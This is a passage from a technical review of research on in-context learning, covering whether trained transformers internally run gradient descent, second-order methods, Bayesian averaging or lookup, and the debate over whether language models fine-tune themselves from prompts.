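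Two groups then proved that, under certain assumptions, the gradient step is the best solution available to a single linear attention layer. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, assumed inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, targets without noise, and a linear rule whose weights are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. The lowest possible average error is then achieved by one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, the best step size with n examples is

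1 / ( λ(n + 1)/n + S/n )

where S is the sum of the variances in all directions. Suppose the variances are 4 and 1. With 20 examples the best step sizes are 0.22 and 0.77, which nearly compensate for the difference in variance. With two examples they are 0.12 and 0.25, since a small sample is a less reliable guide and calls for shorter steps.

If all d directions have variance 1, the optimum is plain gradient descent with a learning rate of n/(n + d + 1). The best single layer may still predict poorly. With ten examples in ten dimensions, it has 11/21, or about 52%, of the squared error of always answering zero. Ordinary least squares would recover the rule exactly from the same ten examples.

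*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) allows Gaussian noise in the targets and proves that every optimal layer takes the gradient step if the inputs vary equally in all directions. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the rule's weights vary most in the directions where the inputs vary least, the optimum is again a preconditioned step, with the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix as the preconditioner.

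Their proof also shows why gradient descent appears. With noisy data, the best possible predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Computing it requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, which a linear attention layer can't do because it can only multiply and add. Because rotating the random problems doesn't change their distribution, the layer's best approximation is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is one step of gradient descent from zero weights.

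Mahankali and colleagues found that the layer still takes one step of gradient descent towards a linear model when the targets come from nonlinear functions, such as random neural networks, as long as rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the function leaves the distribution of functions unchanged. This is because the layer's design does not let it use anything more complex.

On this account, the layer carries out gradient descent because that is the best approximation it can compute, not because gradient descent trained it. The optimal weights depend on the layer's design, the data and the loss, and they would be just as optimal if another training method had found them. This counts against the idea that a network inherits a special competence in gradient descent from being trained by it.

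The theorems describe the best weights, but training might not reach them. Ahn and colleagues note that *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that gradient descent does reach them for a single layer. Less is known about deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues showed that L layers perform L preconditioned steps if most entries of their matrices are zero. They found the optimum for two such layers under a further symmetry condition. For more layers, they proved only that the training loss becomes almost flat at certain weights. These weights implement preconditioned steps or, when fewer entries are forced to zero, a generalized GD++. Training could in principle settle elsewhere, but in their experiments with three layers it settled on these weights and the loss fell almost to zero.

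### Closer to an ordinary transformer

Language models mostly use softmax attention, which fits the construction less well. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match one gradient step. When match scores are small, the softmax gives each example an equal share plus a part roughly proportional to its score, and the equal shares distort the sum. A second head can subtract the equal shares, and the weights of a trained two-head layer showed this pattern. That layer came much closer to gradient descent than the single head did, but its loss was still higher than gradient descent's.

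In ordinary text, an input and its target occupy different positions. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on sequences that alternated between inputs and targets. The first layer apparently learned to copy each target next to its input. This left only the second layer to carry out gradient descent, and the network matched one step rather than two. The copying worked only with softmax attention in the first layer, and training took about ten times as long.

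*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a gradient step from ordinary transformer layers, including softmax attention and feed-forward networks. One layer can move numbers between positions, multiply matrices, divide, or apply a linear function. A fixed number of layers can combine these operations to carry out one gradient step on one example, and the vectors need only grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions, d. Repeating these layers gives more steps.

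They also showed that a transformer can compute ridge regression directly, by updating the inverse matrix one example at a time. This again takes a fixed number of layers per example, though the vectors must grow with d². An ordinary transformer can therefore carry out gradient descent and at least one better method. Experiments are needed to show which one a trained network uses. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, trained networks behaved more like least squares than like a single gradient step.

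### The inner model is a small regression

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves optimize for an objective of their own. Here the objective is to reduce an inner model's squared error on the examples in the prompt. In their main experiments, the inner model has ten weights and the attention layer around it has 484, in four 11-by-11 matrices. The layer computes a gradient only for the inner model's weights, not for its own.

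The linear model and the transformer differ in how their gradients are computed, as well as in size. For a linear model, the gradient is just each error times its input, which attention can compute directly. To find the gradient for its own weights, a transformer would have to carry errors backwards through all its layers, and the construction does not do this.

Feed-forward networks make the inner model more capable, but the part learned from the prompt is still linear. If a feed-forward network transforms the inputs before the attention layer, the layer can fit a linear model to the transformed inputs, and the result may be a curve. Von Oswald and colleagues demonstrated this by training a transformer to fit sine waves from ten points. The transformer behaved almost exactly like a feed-forward network whose last layer had taken one gradient step and whose earlier layers stayed as training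 had left them.

This work shows that small transformers can emulate gradient descent on a small regression problem, and that the simplest of them learn to do so. These networks can only output a number for a query, so the work gives no reason to expect that they could answer a question about gradient descent. It also doesn't settle whether language models use gradient descent when they learn from a prompt.

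### Layers built around an inner update

Some recent models, including those for test-time training, have the inner update built into their architecture. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the general form, in which a layer contains a small inner model. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step that brings the inner model's output for the token's key closer to the token's value, then applies the updated inner model to the query. The aim is to save memory, since standard attention stores every key and value and needs more memory as the text grows, while an inner model stays the same size.

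*Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) explains that the designs differ in how thoroughly they solve the inner regression. Linear attention takes one gradient step on the whole sequence. DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, takes one step for each key-value pair. The test-time training layer takes steps on small batches, and its inner model is a small feed-forward network. The Mesa layer, which von Oswald developed with other colleagues, computes the exact solution at every token. Its successor, MesaNet, approximates that solution with 30 rounds of an iterative solver, and each round adds computation.

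Newer variants change the memory or the inner model. Kimi Delta Attention, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) covers, lets some parts of the memory fade faster than others. *ParaTTT* (2026) uses an inner model with several layers and updates its hidden layers too, which goes well beyond linear regression. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) points out that not every design uses plain gradient descent.

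Even in these networks, the built-in loss measures how well the memory recalls a value from its key. The trained weights determine what the keys and values contain, so reducing this loss doesn't necessarily mean learning the task the user has in mind. Still, the built-in update makes these networks good candidates for one side of the controlled comparison that gradient descent requires.

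## Which learning algorithm do small trained transformers run?

An ordinary transformer can in principle run several learning algorithms. To find out which ones training produces, researchers train small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, most often random linear regression problems like those above. Because they generate the data themselves, they can calculate exactly what each candidate algorithm would output.

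### The candidates

**Gradient descent** on a single weight reduces the error by a constant factor at each step. With the two examples used earlier, (1, 2) and (2, 4), each step removed a quarter of the remaining error. With several weights, progress depends on the condition number κ, the steepness of the loss in its steepest direction divided by its steepness in its shallowest. If κ is 100 and the learning rate removes all the error in the steepest direction in one step, each step removes only 1% of the remaining error in the shallowest direction, and 89% of it is left after 12 steps.

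**Ridge regression** goes straight to the answer. If X holds one example's input per row and y holds the targets, the weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares if the examples determine the rule. If the targets contain Gaussian noise of variance σ² and the rule's weights are independent Gaussians of variance 1, setting λ = σ² gives the lowest possible average error. The formula specifies only the answer, which a network could reach by more than one procedure.

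**Newton-type methods** are among those procedures. They use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, so they are called second-order methods. The version that matters here, iterative Newton, improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX using only multiplication and subtraction:

M ← 2M − MSM, with w = MXᵀy

In the example with two points, the average of x² is 2.5 and the average of xy is 5, so the correct weight is 5/2.5 = 2. Newton's method approximates 1/2.5 = 0.4 by repeating m ← 2m − 2.5m². Starting from 0.1, it gets 0.175, 0.273, 0.360 and 0.396. Multiplying these values by 5 gives weights of 0.88, 1.37, 1.80 and 1.98. Each iteration squares the remaining fraction of the error, so four iterations reduce the error as much as 16 steps of gradient descent. Each further iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient descent steps.

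**Bayesian averaging over the training tasks** uses a stored list of the rules that appeared in training. It weights each stored rule w⁽ⁱ⁾ by how well it fits the prompt, in proportion to

exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

and averages them. Suppose training included only the rules "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 3", the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains the example (1, 2.4) ten times. Averaging gives a weight of 2.02, because 2 fits better than 3. Ridge regression gives 2.34. With more such examples, averaging approaches 2 and ridge regression approaches 2.4.

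**Lookup of similar examples** predicts a weighted average of the targets in the prompt, giving the most weight to those whose inputs resemble the query. The prediction therefore can't fall outside the range of those targets. Given (1, 2), (2, 4) and the query 3, lookup predicts at most 4, while the linear rule y = 2x gives 6.

Many of these methods give the same answers on familiar data. Enough steps of gradient descent, a few iterations of Newton's method, and least squares all recover a linear rule from plentiful, noise-free examples, so a transformer with a tiny error could be using any of them. Researchers can learn more by looking at the answer partway through the network, using prompts on which the methods disagree, or changing the activations and observing the effect.

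### Progress from layer to layer

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked at intermediate layers. They trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention on up to 40 noiseless examples with 20 inputs each. For every layer, they trained a new linear output stage to make predictions from that layer's activations, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They compared the errors of these predictions with those of each algorithm after different numbers of steps.

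Between the third and ninth layers, each layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the network grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, by contrast, each layer takes one gradient descent step.

The difference was largest on badly conditioned data. With κ = 100, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the 12-layer transformer performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on well-conditioned data. A fixed preconditioner stored in the weights could not have helped much, because the steep and shallow directions changed randomly from prompt to prompt.

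This is good evidence against plain gradient descent, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also improved about as fast as the layers did, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They proved that a transformer can run k iterations of Newton's method in k + 8 layers, but their trained network advanced about three times as fast per layer, so it was probably not using that construction.

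In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) worked out the algorithm from the network's weights. They trained four-layer linear-attention networks to fill in a missing corner of a table of numbers, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. Cutting the network from eight attention heads per layer to one barely affected its accuracy. The remaining weight matrices were almost diagonal, with only three numbers that varied from layer to layer. An algorithm based on this pattern reproduced the network's activations at every layer, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006.

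The algorithm was GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also changes the inputs, which von Oswald and colleagues had found in deeper linear networks. Lutz and colleagues proved that, with suitable constants, the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of κ. They regard it as closer to Newton's method and reject the name GD++, partly because of this speed and partly because nobody trained the network to estimate the weights of a linear model. The second reason is not very convincing, since changing the data can have the same effect on predictions as changing a model's weights. The speed is a better reason, because plain gradient descent can't match it.

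The dispute over whether these transformers run gradient descent or Newton's method is therefore partly about names. A step of GD++ contains something like a gradient step, but repeated steps converge like a second-order method. The speed of convergence matters more than the name in judging whether transformers resemble the process that trained them. Ordinary gradient descent training does not rescale the data between steps to even out the curvature, as GD++ does.

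### Looped transformers

A network's design can encourage repeated gradient steps if training doesn't produce them by itself. A looped transformer applies the same layer several times, just as gradient descent repeats the same update. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) proves that the best looped network with linear attention takes several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. An idealized form of gradient-descent training finds this solution.

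*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the looped network in that proof does no better than a single layer taking one step. It then proves that, in the same setting, two or more loops can do better than one layer, and that the error becomes very small when the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input dimension. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that, for a closely related task, the error after T loops is at most proportional to exp(−T/2κ). Under this bound, the number of loops has to grow in proportion to κ, as it does for gradient descent but not for Newton's method.

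Even a looped network may not learn the standard gradient descent update. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, worked out the best weights for a linear network that applies one layer twice to problems with two inputs. The best preconditioner only rescales the gradient when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples, but with 15 or more it also rotates the gradient, so the network no longer steps in the direction of the rescaled gradient. This threshold depends on the input dimension and the number of loops.

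These results show that designing a network to apply the same weights repeatedly can make multi-step gradient descent the best available solution. The 12-layer network that Fu and colleagues studied had separate weights in each layer and behaved differently.

### Remembered rules and new ones

A network that runs gradient descent or Newton's method works out the rule from the prompt. A network trained on only a few rules could instead recognize which one the prompt uses. Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested this by varying the number of linear rules in training from a handful to about a million (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023). Each prompt had up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and a noisy target, and the noise was new in every prompt even when the rule was repeated.

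An eight-layer transformer trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like Bayesian averaging over those rules. It was nearly optimal on them but poor on new ones. With more training rules, its answers moved towards those of ridge regression. With 32,768, it performed as well as ridge regression even on rules halfway between two training rules.

Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, more training prompts generally moved the network towards averaging over the stored rules, while above it they moved the network towards ridge regression. The second effect is surprising because averaging gives a lower training loss at any finite number of rules. Imprecise memory, at least in a simple form, doesn't explain it, because the transformer also beat a version of averaging that blurred each stored rule by the best possible amount.

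Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold, and enlarging a small network raised it. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled the threshold.

"Bayesian" and "ridge regression" are not really opposites here, because ridge regression is also the Bayesian answer if the rules come from a Gaussian distribution. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use this to describe both kinds of behaviour in the same terms. A memorizing predictor assumes that the rule is one of those in the training data, while a generalizing predictor assumes that it comes from the wider distribution from which the researchers drew those rules. They model the network's prediction as

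p × memorizing prediction + (1 − p) × generalizing prediction

where p depends on how well each strategy has explained the training data and how complex it is. With three fitted parameters, this formula predicted the outputs of transformers almost perfectly on linear regression, a classification task, and a task of estimating the proportions of coloured balls in an urn. It also accounts for a reversal that occurs with intermediate numbers of rules, when networks first generalize and later memorize. The generalizing strategy is simpler, so it wins early on, but memorizing fits the training data better and eventually outweighs the cost of its complexity.

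The formula describes behaviour without using the weights, so its success doesn't show that a network contains two separate mechanisms. A single computation that changed gradually during training could produce the same mixture.

### Competing circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found separate mechanisms by examining the internals of two-layer transformers. The transformers read sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The network could generalize by counting which states had followed the current one earlier in the prompt, or memorize by identifying the chain and retrieving its table. Cruder versions of both strategies used only how often each state occurred.

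The researchers traced the circuits by replacing the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the output changed. In the generalizing circuit, the first attention layer records at each position which state came before it. The second layer finds the positions where that recorded state matches the current one and averages the states at those positions. Researchers call this an induction head, and it is a way of looking up similar examples.

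In the memorizing circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence. The result is a task vector, which compactly represents the chain that produced the sequence. A feed-forward network uses this vector to find the right probabilities. When the researchers copied the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the network predicted with chain B's probabilities. Passing this kind of swap test is much stronger evidence of how a network works than matching outputs.

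The circuit that developed depended on the number of chains in training. Below about 94 chains, the network memorized first and never formed the induction head. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it generalized first and memorized later. Above that, Gibson and colleagues expect it to keep generalizing indefinitely, since it can't store so many tables.

The lower threshold resulted from a race between learning to generalize and memorizing the chains. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains from different random starting weights, some developed the induction head early and the rest never developed it during the experiment. Slowing the learning of the generalizing circuit, without changing the network's design, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network each chain's identity made memorizing easier and raised the threshold tenfold.

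A transformer can also use a task vector to generalize, not just to memorize. A stripped-down network without an induction head generalized almost perfectly when it was trained on many chains and its task vector had at least 100 entries, enough to hold a whole transition table. Two different mechanisms can therefore produce the same optimal predictions, as researchers also proposed for the Clock and Pizza algorithms in modular addition.

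Circuits can also help each other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a classification task on which in-context learning appears and then fades. A hybrid strategy replaces it, using labels stored in the weights but still depending on the prompt. The two strategies compete in the first layer and cooperate in the second. This cooperation allows in-context learning to emerge even though training eventually favours the hybrid. So a network may have no single learning algorithm, or may have one for only part of its training.

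### Changing the data

Unfamiliar prompts can separate methods that agree on familiar ones. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials whose inputs and coefficients all lay between −1 and 1. They then drew the coefficients from wider ranges. There was no noise, so the prompt still determined the polynomial and least squares remained exact. For straight lines, the mean squared errors were as follows:

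| Largest coefficient | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.00009 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 0.0023 |

Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on functions of the inputs, here with a polynomial kernel. In the last row, always answering zero would give an error of about 44, so the transformer had lost most of its ability to use the examples.

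Which algorithms such a failure rules out depends on what has changed. A failure on larger inputs, like that of von Oswald and colleagues' trained layer, counts against exact least squares but not against gradient descent, because larger inputs make the loss steeper and a fixed learning rate can become too large. If the inputs in the two-point example were ten times larger, a learning rate of 0.1 would multiply the error by −24 at each step.

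Larger targets are a better test. If every target in the prompt doubles, the predictions of least squares, ridge regression with a fixed λ, iterative Newton and gradient descent from zero weights all double too. Naim and colleagues multiplied the targets by increasing factors and found that the transformer's predictions grew much more slowly than the targets, so it does not exactly match any of the four methods.

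Part of the cause is the final normalization, a rescaling step before the output that limits how large a prediction can be. But a network trained without it had a similar error with coefficients up to 10: 36, compared with 27 for the network that had it. Naim and colleagues also found that attention became concentrated on very few positions when the query lay far outside the training range. In the first layer, attention was as concentrated as if it were split equally among about 1.8 positions. Making attention less concentrated did not fix the failure, so concentration alone can't explain it.

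They conclude that the networks have not learned a general procedure, which seems right, but the networks may still run something like regression within the familiar range. A transformer has to approximate multiplication with softmax attention and feed-forward networks, and an approximation that is accurate for small numbers can fail for large ones. An electronic circuit that multiplies correctly up to its voltage limit is still a multiplier within that limit. A claim such as "this transformer runs Newton's method" should therefore state the range over which it holds.

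Prompts can also differ from the standard set-up in how their examples relate to each other. Experiments usually draw them independently, but neighbouring parts of a text or a series of measurements tend to be alike. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, showed that a prompt of ℓ correlated examples is worth as much to a linear-attention model as a shorter prompt of independent ones:

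effective length = ℓ × (1 + ρ)/(k + ρ)

Here ρ is the noise variance, and k measures the correlation between examples, with k = 1 when they are independent. The formula holds when the correlations are weak and the query is unrelated to the examples. For instance, 40 correlated examples are equivalent to about 22 independent ones when ρ = 0.25 and k = 2.

If the query also resembles recent examples, the error falls much further with softmax attention than with linear attention. Softmax attention can give extra weight to the most relevant examples, whereas linear attention can only use summary statistics of the prompt. The two therefore favour different methods on the same data, and softmax is better suited to lookup.

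A rule can also change partway through a prompt. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers examples of a linear function followed by examples of a quadratic one. More linear examples made the predictions for the quadratic function worse, and more quadratic examples helped, with diminishing returns. This interference doesn't identify the algorithm, because any method that fits one rule to the whole prompt would show it. The order of training also affected recovery from the change, which prompts with a single rule can't test. Networks trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest, while those trained on a random mixture recovered worst.

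### Does training by gradient descent favour gradient descent inside?

The strongest evidence against such a preference is a comparison by Fu and colleagues, who trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same regression task and with the same procedure as their transformer. The LSTM made larger errors and favoured recent examples, much like online gradient descent, which updates its weights on one example at a time. The transformer, which can go back to every example, learned something like a second-order method. Both networks were trained by gradient descent, so the difference must come from their designs.

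The task matters just as much. Gradient descent also trained the networks that read Markov chains, but those networks learned to count transitions or look up stored tables. On regression, a single linear layer can do no better than one gradient step, but networks with more layers can run faster methods, and they learned to do so in training. Lutz and colleagues got essentially the same update rule when they limited the size of the attention matrices or divided the data between heads, so some solutions suit a task well enough to persist when the design changes.

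The training method can still affect which algorithm a network learns. In the experiment with 94 chains, changing how fast one circuit learned changed which algorithm the network ended up with. Raventós and colleagues' networks settled on ridge regression even though another solution had a lower training loss. Gradient descent seems to favour algorithms that it can reach quickly and that are simple for the network to represent, but these experiments give no evidence that it favours algorithms that resemble itself. Gradient descent trained all of the networks described here, so they can't show what another training method would have produced. A direct test would train the same transformer without gradients, for example by evolutionary search, and check whether the inner algorithm changes.

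On linear regression, the recurrent network's forward pass resembled gradient descent more closely than the transformer's did. This also complicates using a recurrent network as a control when testing whether transformers have a special advantage with gradient descent.

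## Do language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

The small transformers above trained on nothing but prompts made of examples and a query, so learning from the prompt was the only way to lower their loss. Language models train on ordinary text, and in-context learning is a by-product. They might do it in a completely different way. The claim that they do it by gradient descent also comes in three versions, which are easy to confuse:

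- Some set of weights would make a transformer carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.
- Language models, with the weights they actually have, learn from prompts by gradient descent on a small inner model.
- Language models in effect fine-tune themselves, so that a prompt does what gradient steps on the model's own weights would do.

The construction for linear regression proves that some weights could carry out gradient descent. But Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that it doesn't follow that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The dispute is therefore about whether language models train an inner model and whether they fine-tune themselves, and these claims need different evidence. An inner model might have only a few weights and disappear at the end of the forward pass, whereas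 self-fine-tuning would have to reproduce the effect of changing a large part of the network.

### The case for self-fine-tuning

The idea that models fine-tune themselves comes from Dai and colleagues. They start with a single layer of weights W₀ that gradient descent has changed by ΔW, which is again a sum of error signals eᵢ times inputs xᵢ. For a new input x, the layer's output is therefore

(W₀ + ΔW) x = W₀ x + Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ · x)

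The sum on the right has the form of linear attention, with the old inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues then apply the same algebra in reverse. They take an attention head, leave out the softmax, and separate the contribution of the examples in the prompt from that of the query's own text:

output = (W_own + Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

Without any examples, the head would effectively apply the matrix W_own. The sum over the example tokens looks like an update to that matrix, so Dai and colleagues call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients."

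But the formula holds whatever the values contain. In a real training step, eᵢ depends on how wrong the model was about example i, whereas in an attention head, vᵢ is a token's vector multiplied by a fixed matrix and need not measure any error. Only experiments, therefore, can show whether the model is fine-tuning itself.

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification datasets. A typical task was to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They gave each model up to 32 labelled examples in a prompt, then fine-tuned the original model on the same examples and compared the results. To make the two procedures as similar as possible, they let fine-tuning change only the key and value matrices and took one training step per example, in the same order as in the prompt.

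They found similarities of four kinds:

- Of the test questions that fine-tuning corrected, the prompt also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.
- Both procedures moved the output of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles) was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about 0 for random changes.
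- The attention weights within the query's own text were more similar to those of the fine-tuned model than to those of the original. The average similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.44 in the smaller model and from 0.36 to 0.43 in the larger one.
- The prompted model's ranking of the example tokens by attention agreed slightly with a ranking derived from the fine-tuned model, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21.

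The prompted models answered most questions correctly, which makes the overlap in corrected answers less impressive. On one of the film review datasets, the smaller model with a prompt correctly answered 92% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected and 93% of all questions. The overlap exceeded the model's overall accuracy on four of the six datasets, but this could be because fine-tuning corrects the easier questions.

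Putting examples in the prompt also worked much better than fine-tuning. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model's accuracy was about 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and just over 75% with the examples in its prompt. If the prompt amounts to fine-tuning, it is much more effective than the fine-tuning in the experiment.

Dai and colleagues offered further evidence based on momentum, a refinement of gradient descent that keeps some of the motion from earlier steps. By analogy, they trained a model of 350 million weights with a fading sum of earlier values added to the output of each attention layer. It averaged 54.7% on six in-context learning tasks, against 51.9% for an ordinary transformer. However, the added sum also makes the model favour recent text, which they note is helpful in language modelling. That could explain the improvement even if attention had nothing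 to do with gradient descent.

### Untrained models can score as high

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that the way Dai and colleagues calculated the similarity of attention outputs can produce a positive score even when there is no underlying similarity. A cosine similarity of 0.2 is far above what random vectors would give by chance, but they are the wrong comparison for a score calculated this way.

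Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length 1 before measuring how much it changed. Suppose the original output is (1, 0, 0), and one procedure adds (0, √3, 0) to it while the other adds (0, 0, √3). These changes are at right angles, so their similarity should be 0. But both new outputs have length 2, and scaling them to length 1 gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). The changes from the original output are now (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87), and their cosine similarity is 0.25. The similarity rises because scaling shortens the original part of both outputs by the same amount. Deutch and colleagues showed that two random changes of this size give a score of 0.25 in general, which is higher than the averages that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model, leaving out the scaling lowered the average from 0.19 to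 0.10.

They then ran the comparison on a model with random weights. An untrained model can't learn from a prompt, so any similarity between its response to a prompt and its response to fine-tuning must have some other cause. Across the five datasets they reported results for, the changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to attention outputs had an average similarity of about 0.09 in both the trained and the untrained model. A model with trained token vectors but otherwise random layers scored 0.12.

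The result for attention weights is less one-sided. Dai and colleagues had compared the weights themselves, which are bound to be similar if neither procedure changes them much. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes, and similarity averaged 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one. Most of the difference came from two of the datasets, and on two others the untrained model scored slightly higher. So training may add some similarity to fine-tuning, but much of the similarity Dai and colleagues measured also appears without training.

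### A layer can't see the layers above it

Deutch and colleagues also raised an objection that doesn't depend on any similarity score. The gradient for layer 5 depends on what later layers did with layer 5's output, because the backward pass starts at the model's output. In a forward pass, layer 5 runs before those layers, so the only information it can use from other positions in the prompt is what layers 1 to 4 produced there. A prompt therefore can't change layer 5's output the way a true gradient step would, unless the earlier layers predict what the later ones will do.

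This rules out self-fine-tuning as an exact description, but a model could still do something similar that respects the order of the layers. Deutch and colleagues tried one such method. They converted each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, using the matrix that normally does this after the last layer. They then computed the loss of that prediction and used it to update that layer alone, with no error signal from any other layer. The averages over six datasets for the smaller model were as follows:

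| What they compared with in-context learning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-by-layer fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Change in attention output, after scaling | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Change in attention weights | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Attention weights themselves | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The layer-by-layer method came closer to in-context learning on the three measures of change, though not on every dataset. It also clearly beat the untrained models on changes in attention weights, but its lead on changes in attention output was mostly small. The similarity between its updates and those of ordinary fine-tuning was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so it was not simply an approximation of that method.

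These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues warn that the improvement could simply come from changing the layers more. Their method produced larger gradients, and they used the same learning rates for both methods. The experiment only suggests that a looser version of the idea is worth testing.

### The weights and the order of the examples

Shen and colleagues argued against both the inner model and self-fine-tuning. One of their arguments is that the weights of real language models look nothing like the hand-built ones. They tested LLaMA-7B, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If the construction by von Oswald and colleagues used that many numbers for the input and as many again for the target, its query and key matrices would have about 67 million entries each. In each matrix, 4,096 entries would be ones and the rest, more than 99.99%, would be zeros. Far fewer of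 the entries in LLaMA-7B's matrices are close to zero.

This shows that LLaMA doesn't contain the construction as written, but it could still contain the algorithm in another form. If a network stored inputs and targets in a rotated coordinate system, the same construction would give the same answers, but its matrices would have hardly any zeros. Shen and colleagues also note that the hand-built weights include a division by the number of examples, which varies between prompts while the weights stay fixed. This is a problem for the exact formula, though a network could use a fixed learning rate that works acceptably across prompts.

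Shen and colleagues' main argument is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, which full-batch gradient descent doesn't. Gradient descent on a full batch sums the contributions of all examples before changing any weights, so their order makes no difference. But when LLaMA-7B was given the same eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably.

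Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent is also sensitive to order if it handles one example at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiment. For example, suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.5, and two contradictory examples, (1, 4) and (1, 0). Training on (1, 4) first moves the weight to 2, and (1, 0) then lowers it to 1. In the opposite order, (1, 0) leaves the weight at 0 and (1, 4) moves it to 2. Full-batch descent gives 1 in either order.

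The reply is correct in principle, but Shen and colleagues had also tested fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and LLaMA's in-context learning was still much more sensitive to the order of the examples. This is evidence against self-fine-tuning, but it isn't conclusive, because the effect of order on sequential descent depends on the learning rate. It is weaker evidence against an inner model, because the activations for each example in a prompt depend on the text before it. Changing the order therefore also changes the data that an inner model would be fitted to, so even an order-independent algorithm could give different answers.

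Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples from each of four classification datasets and looked at the ten tokens that the model considered most likely. The fine-tuned model's top ten had less in common with the prompted model's than two prompted models had with each other when they saw the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also much less efficient. Here is its accuracy with 8 and 512 examples:

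| Dataset | 8 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (inference) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (inference) | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning needed more examples to do about as well as in-context learning did with a few. They suggest that the model may recognize the task from the examples and then use what it has already learned about that task, which would explain why in-context learning needs so few.

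To test the inner-model version, they repeated the comparison while changing only the value matrix of one layer, either in the middle of the network or near the end. The outputs again differed from those of in-context learning. But they chose these matrices based on earlier work on small transformers, and acknowledge they couldn't search all the possibilities. An inner model could also exist only in the activations, in which case no trained matrix would correspond to it. So their results are strong evidence against self-fine-tuning but don't rule out an inner model.

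### A prompt as a change in the weights

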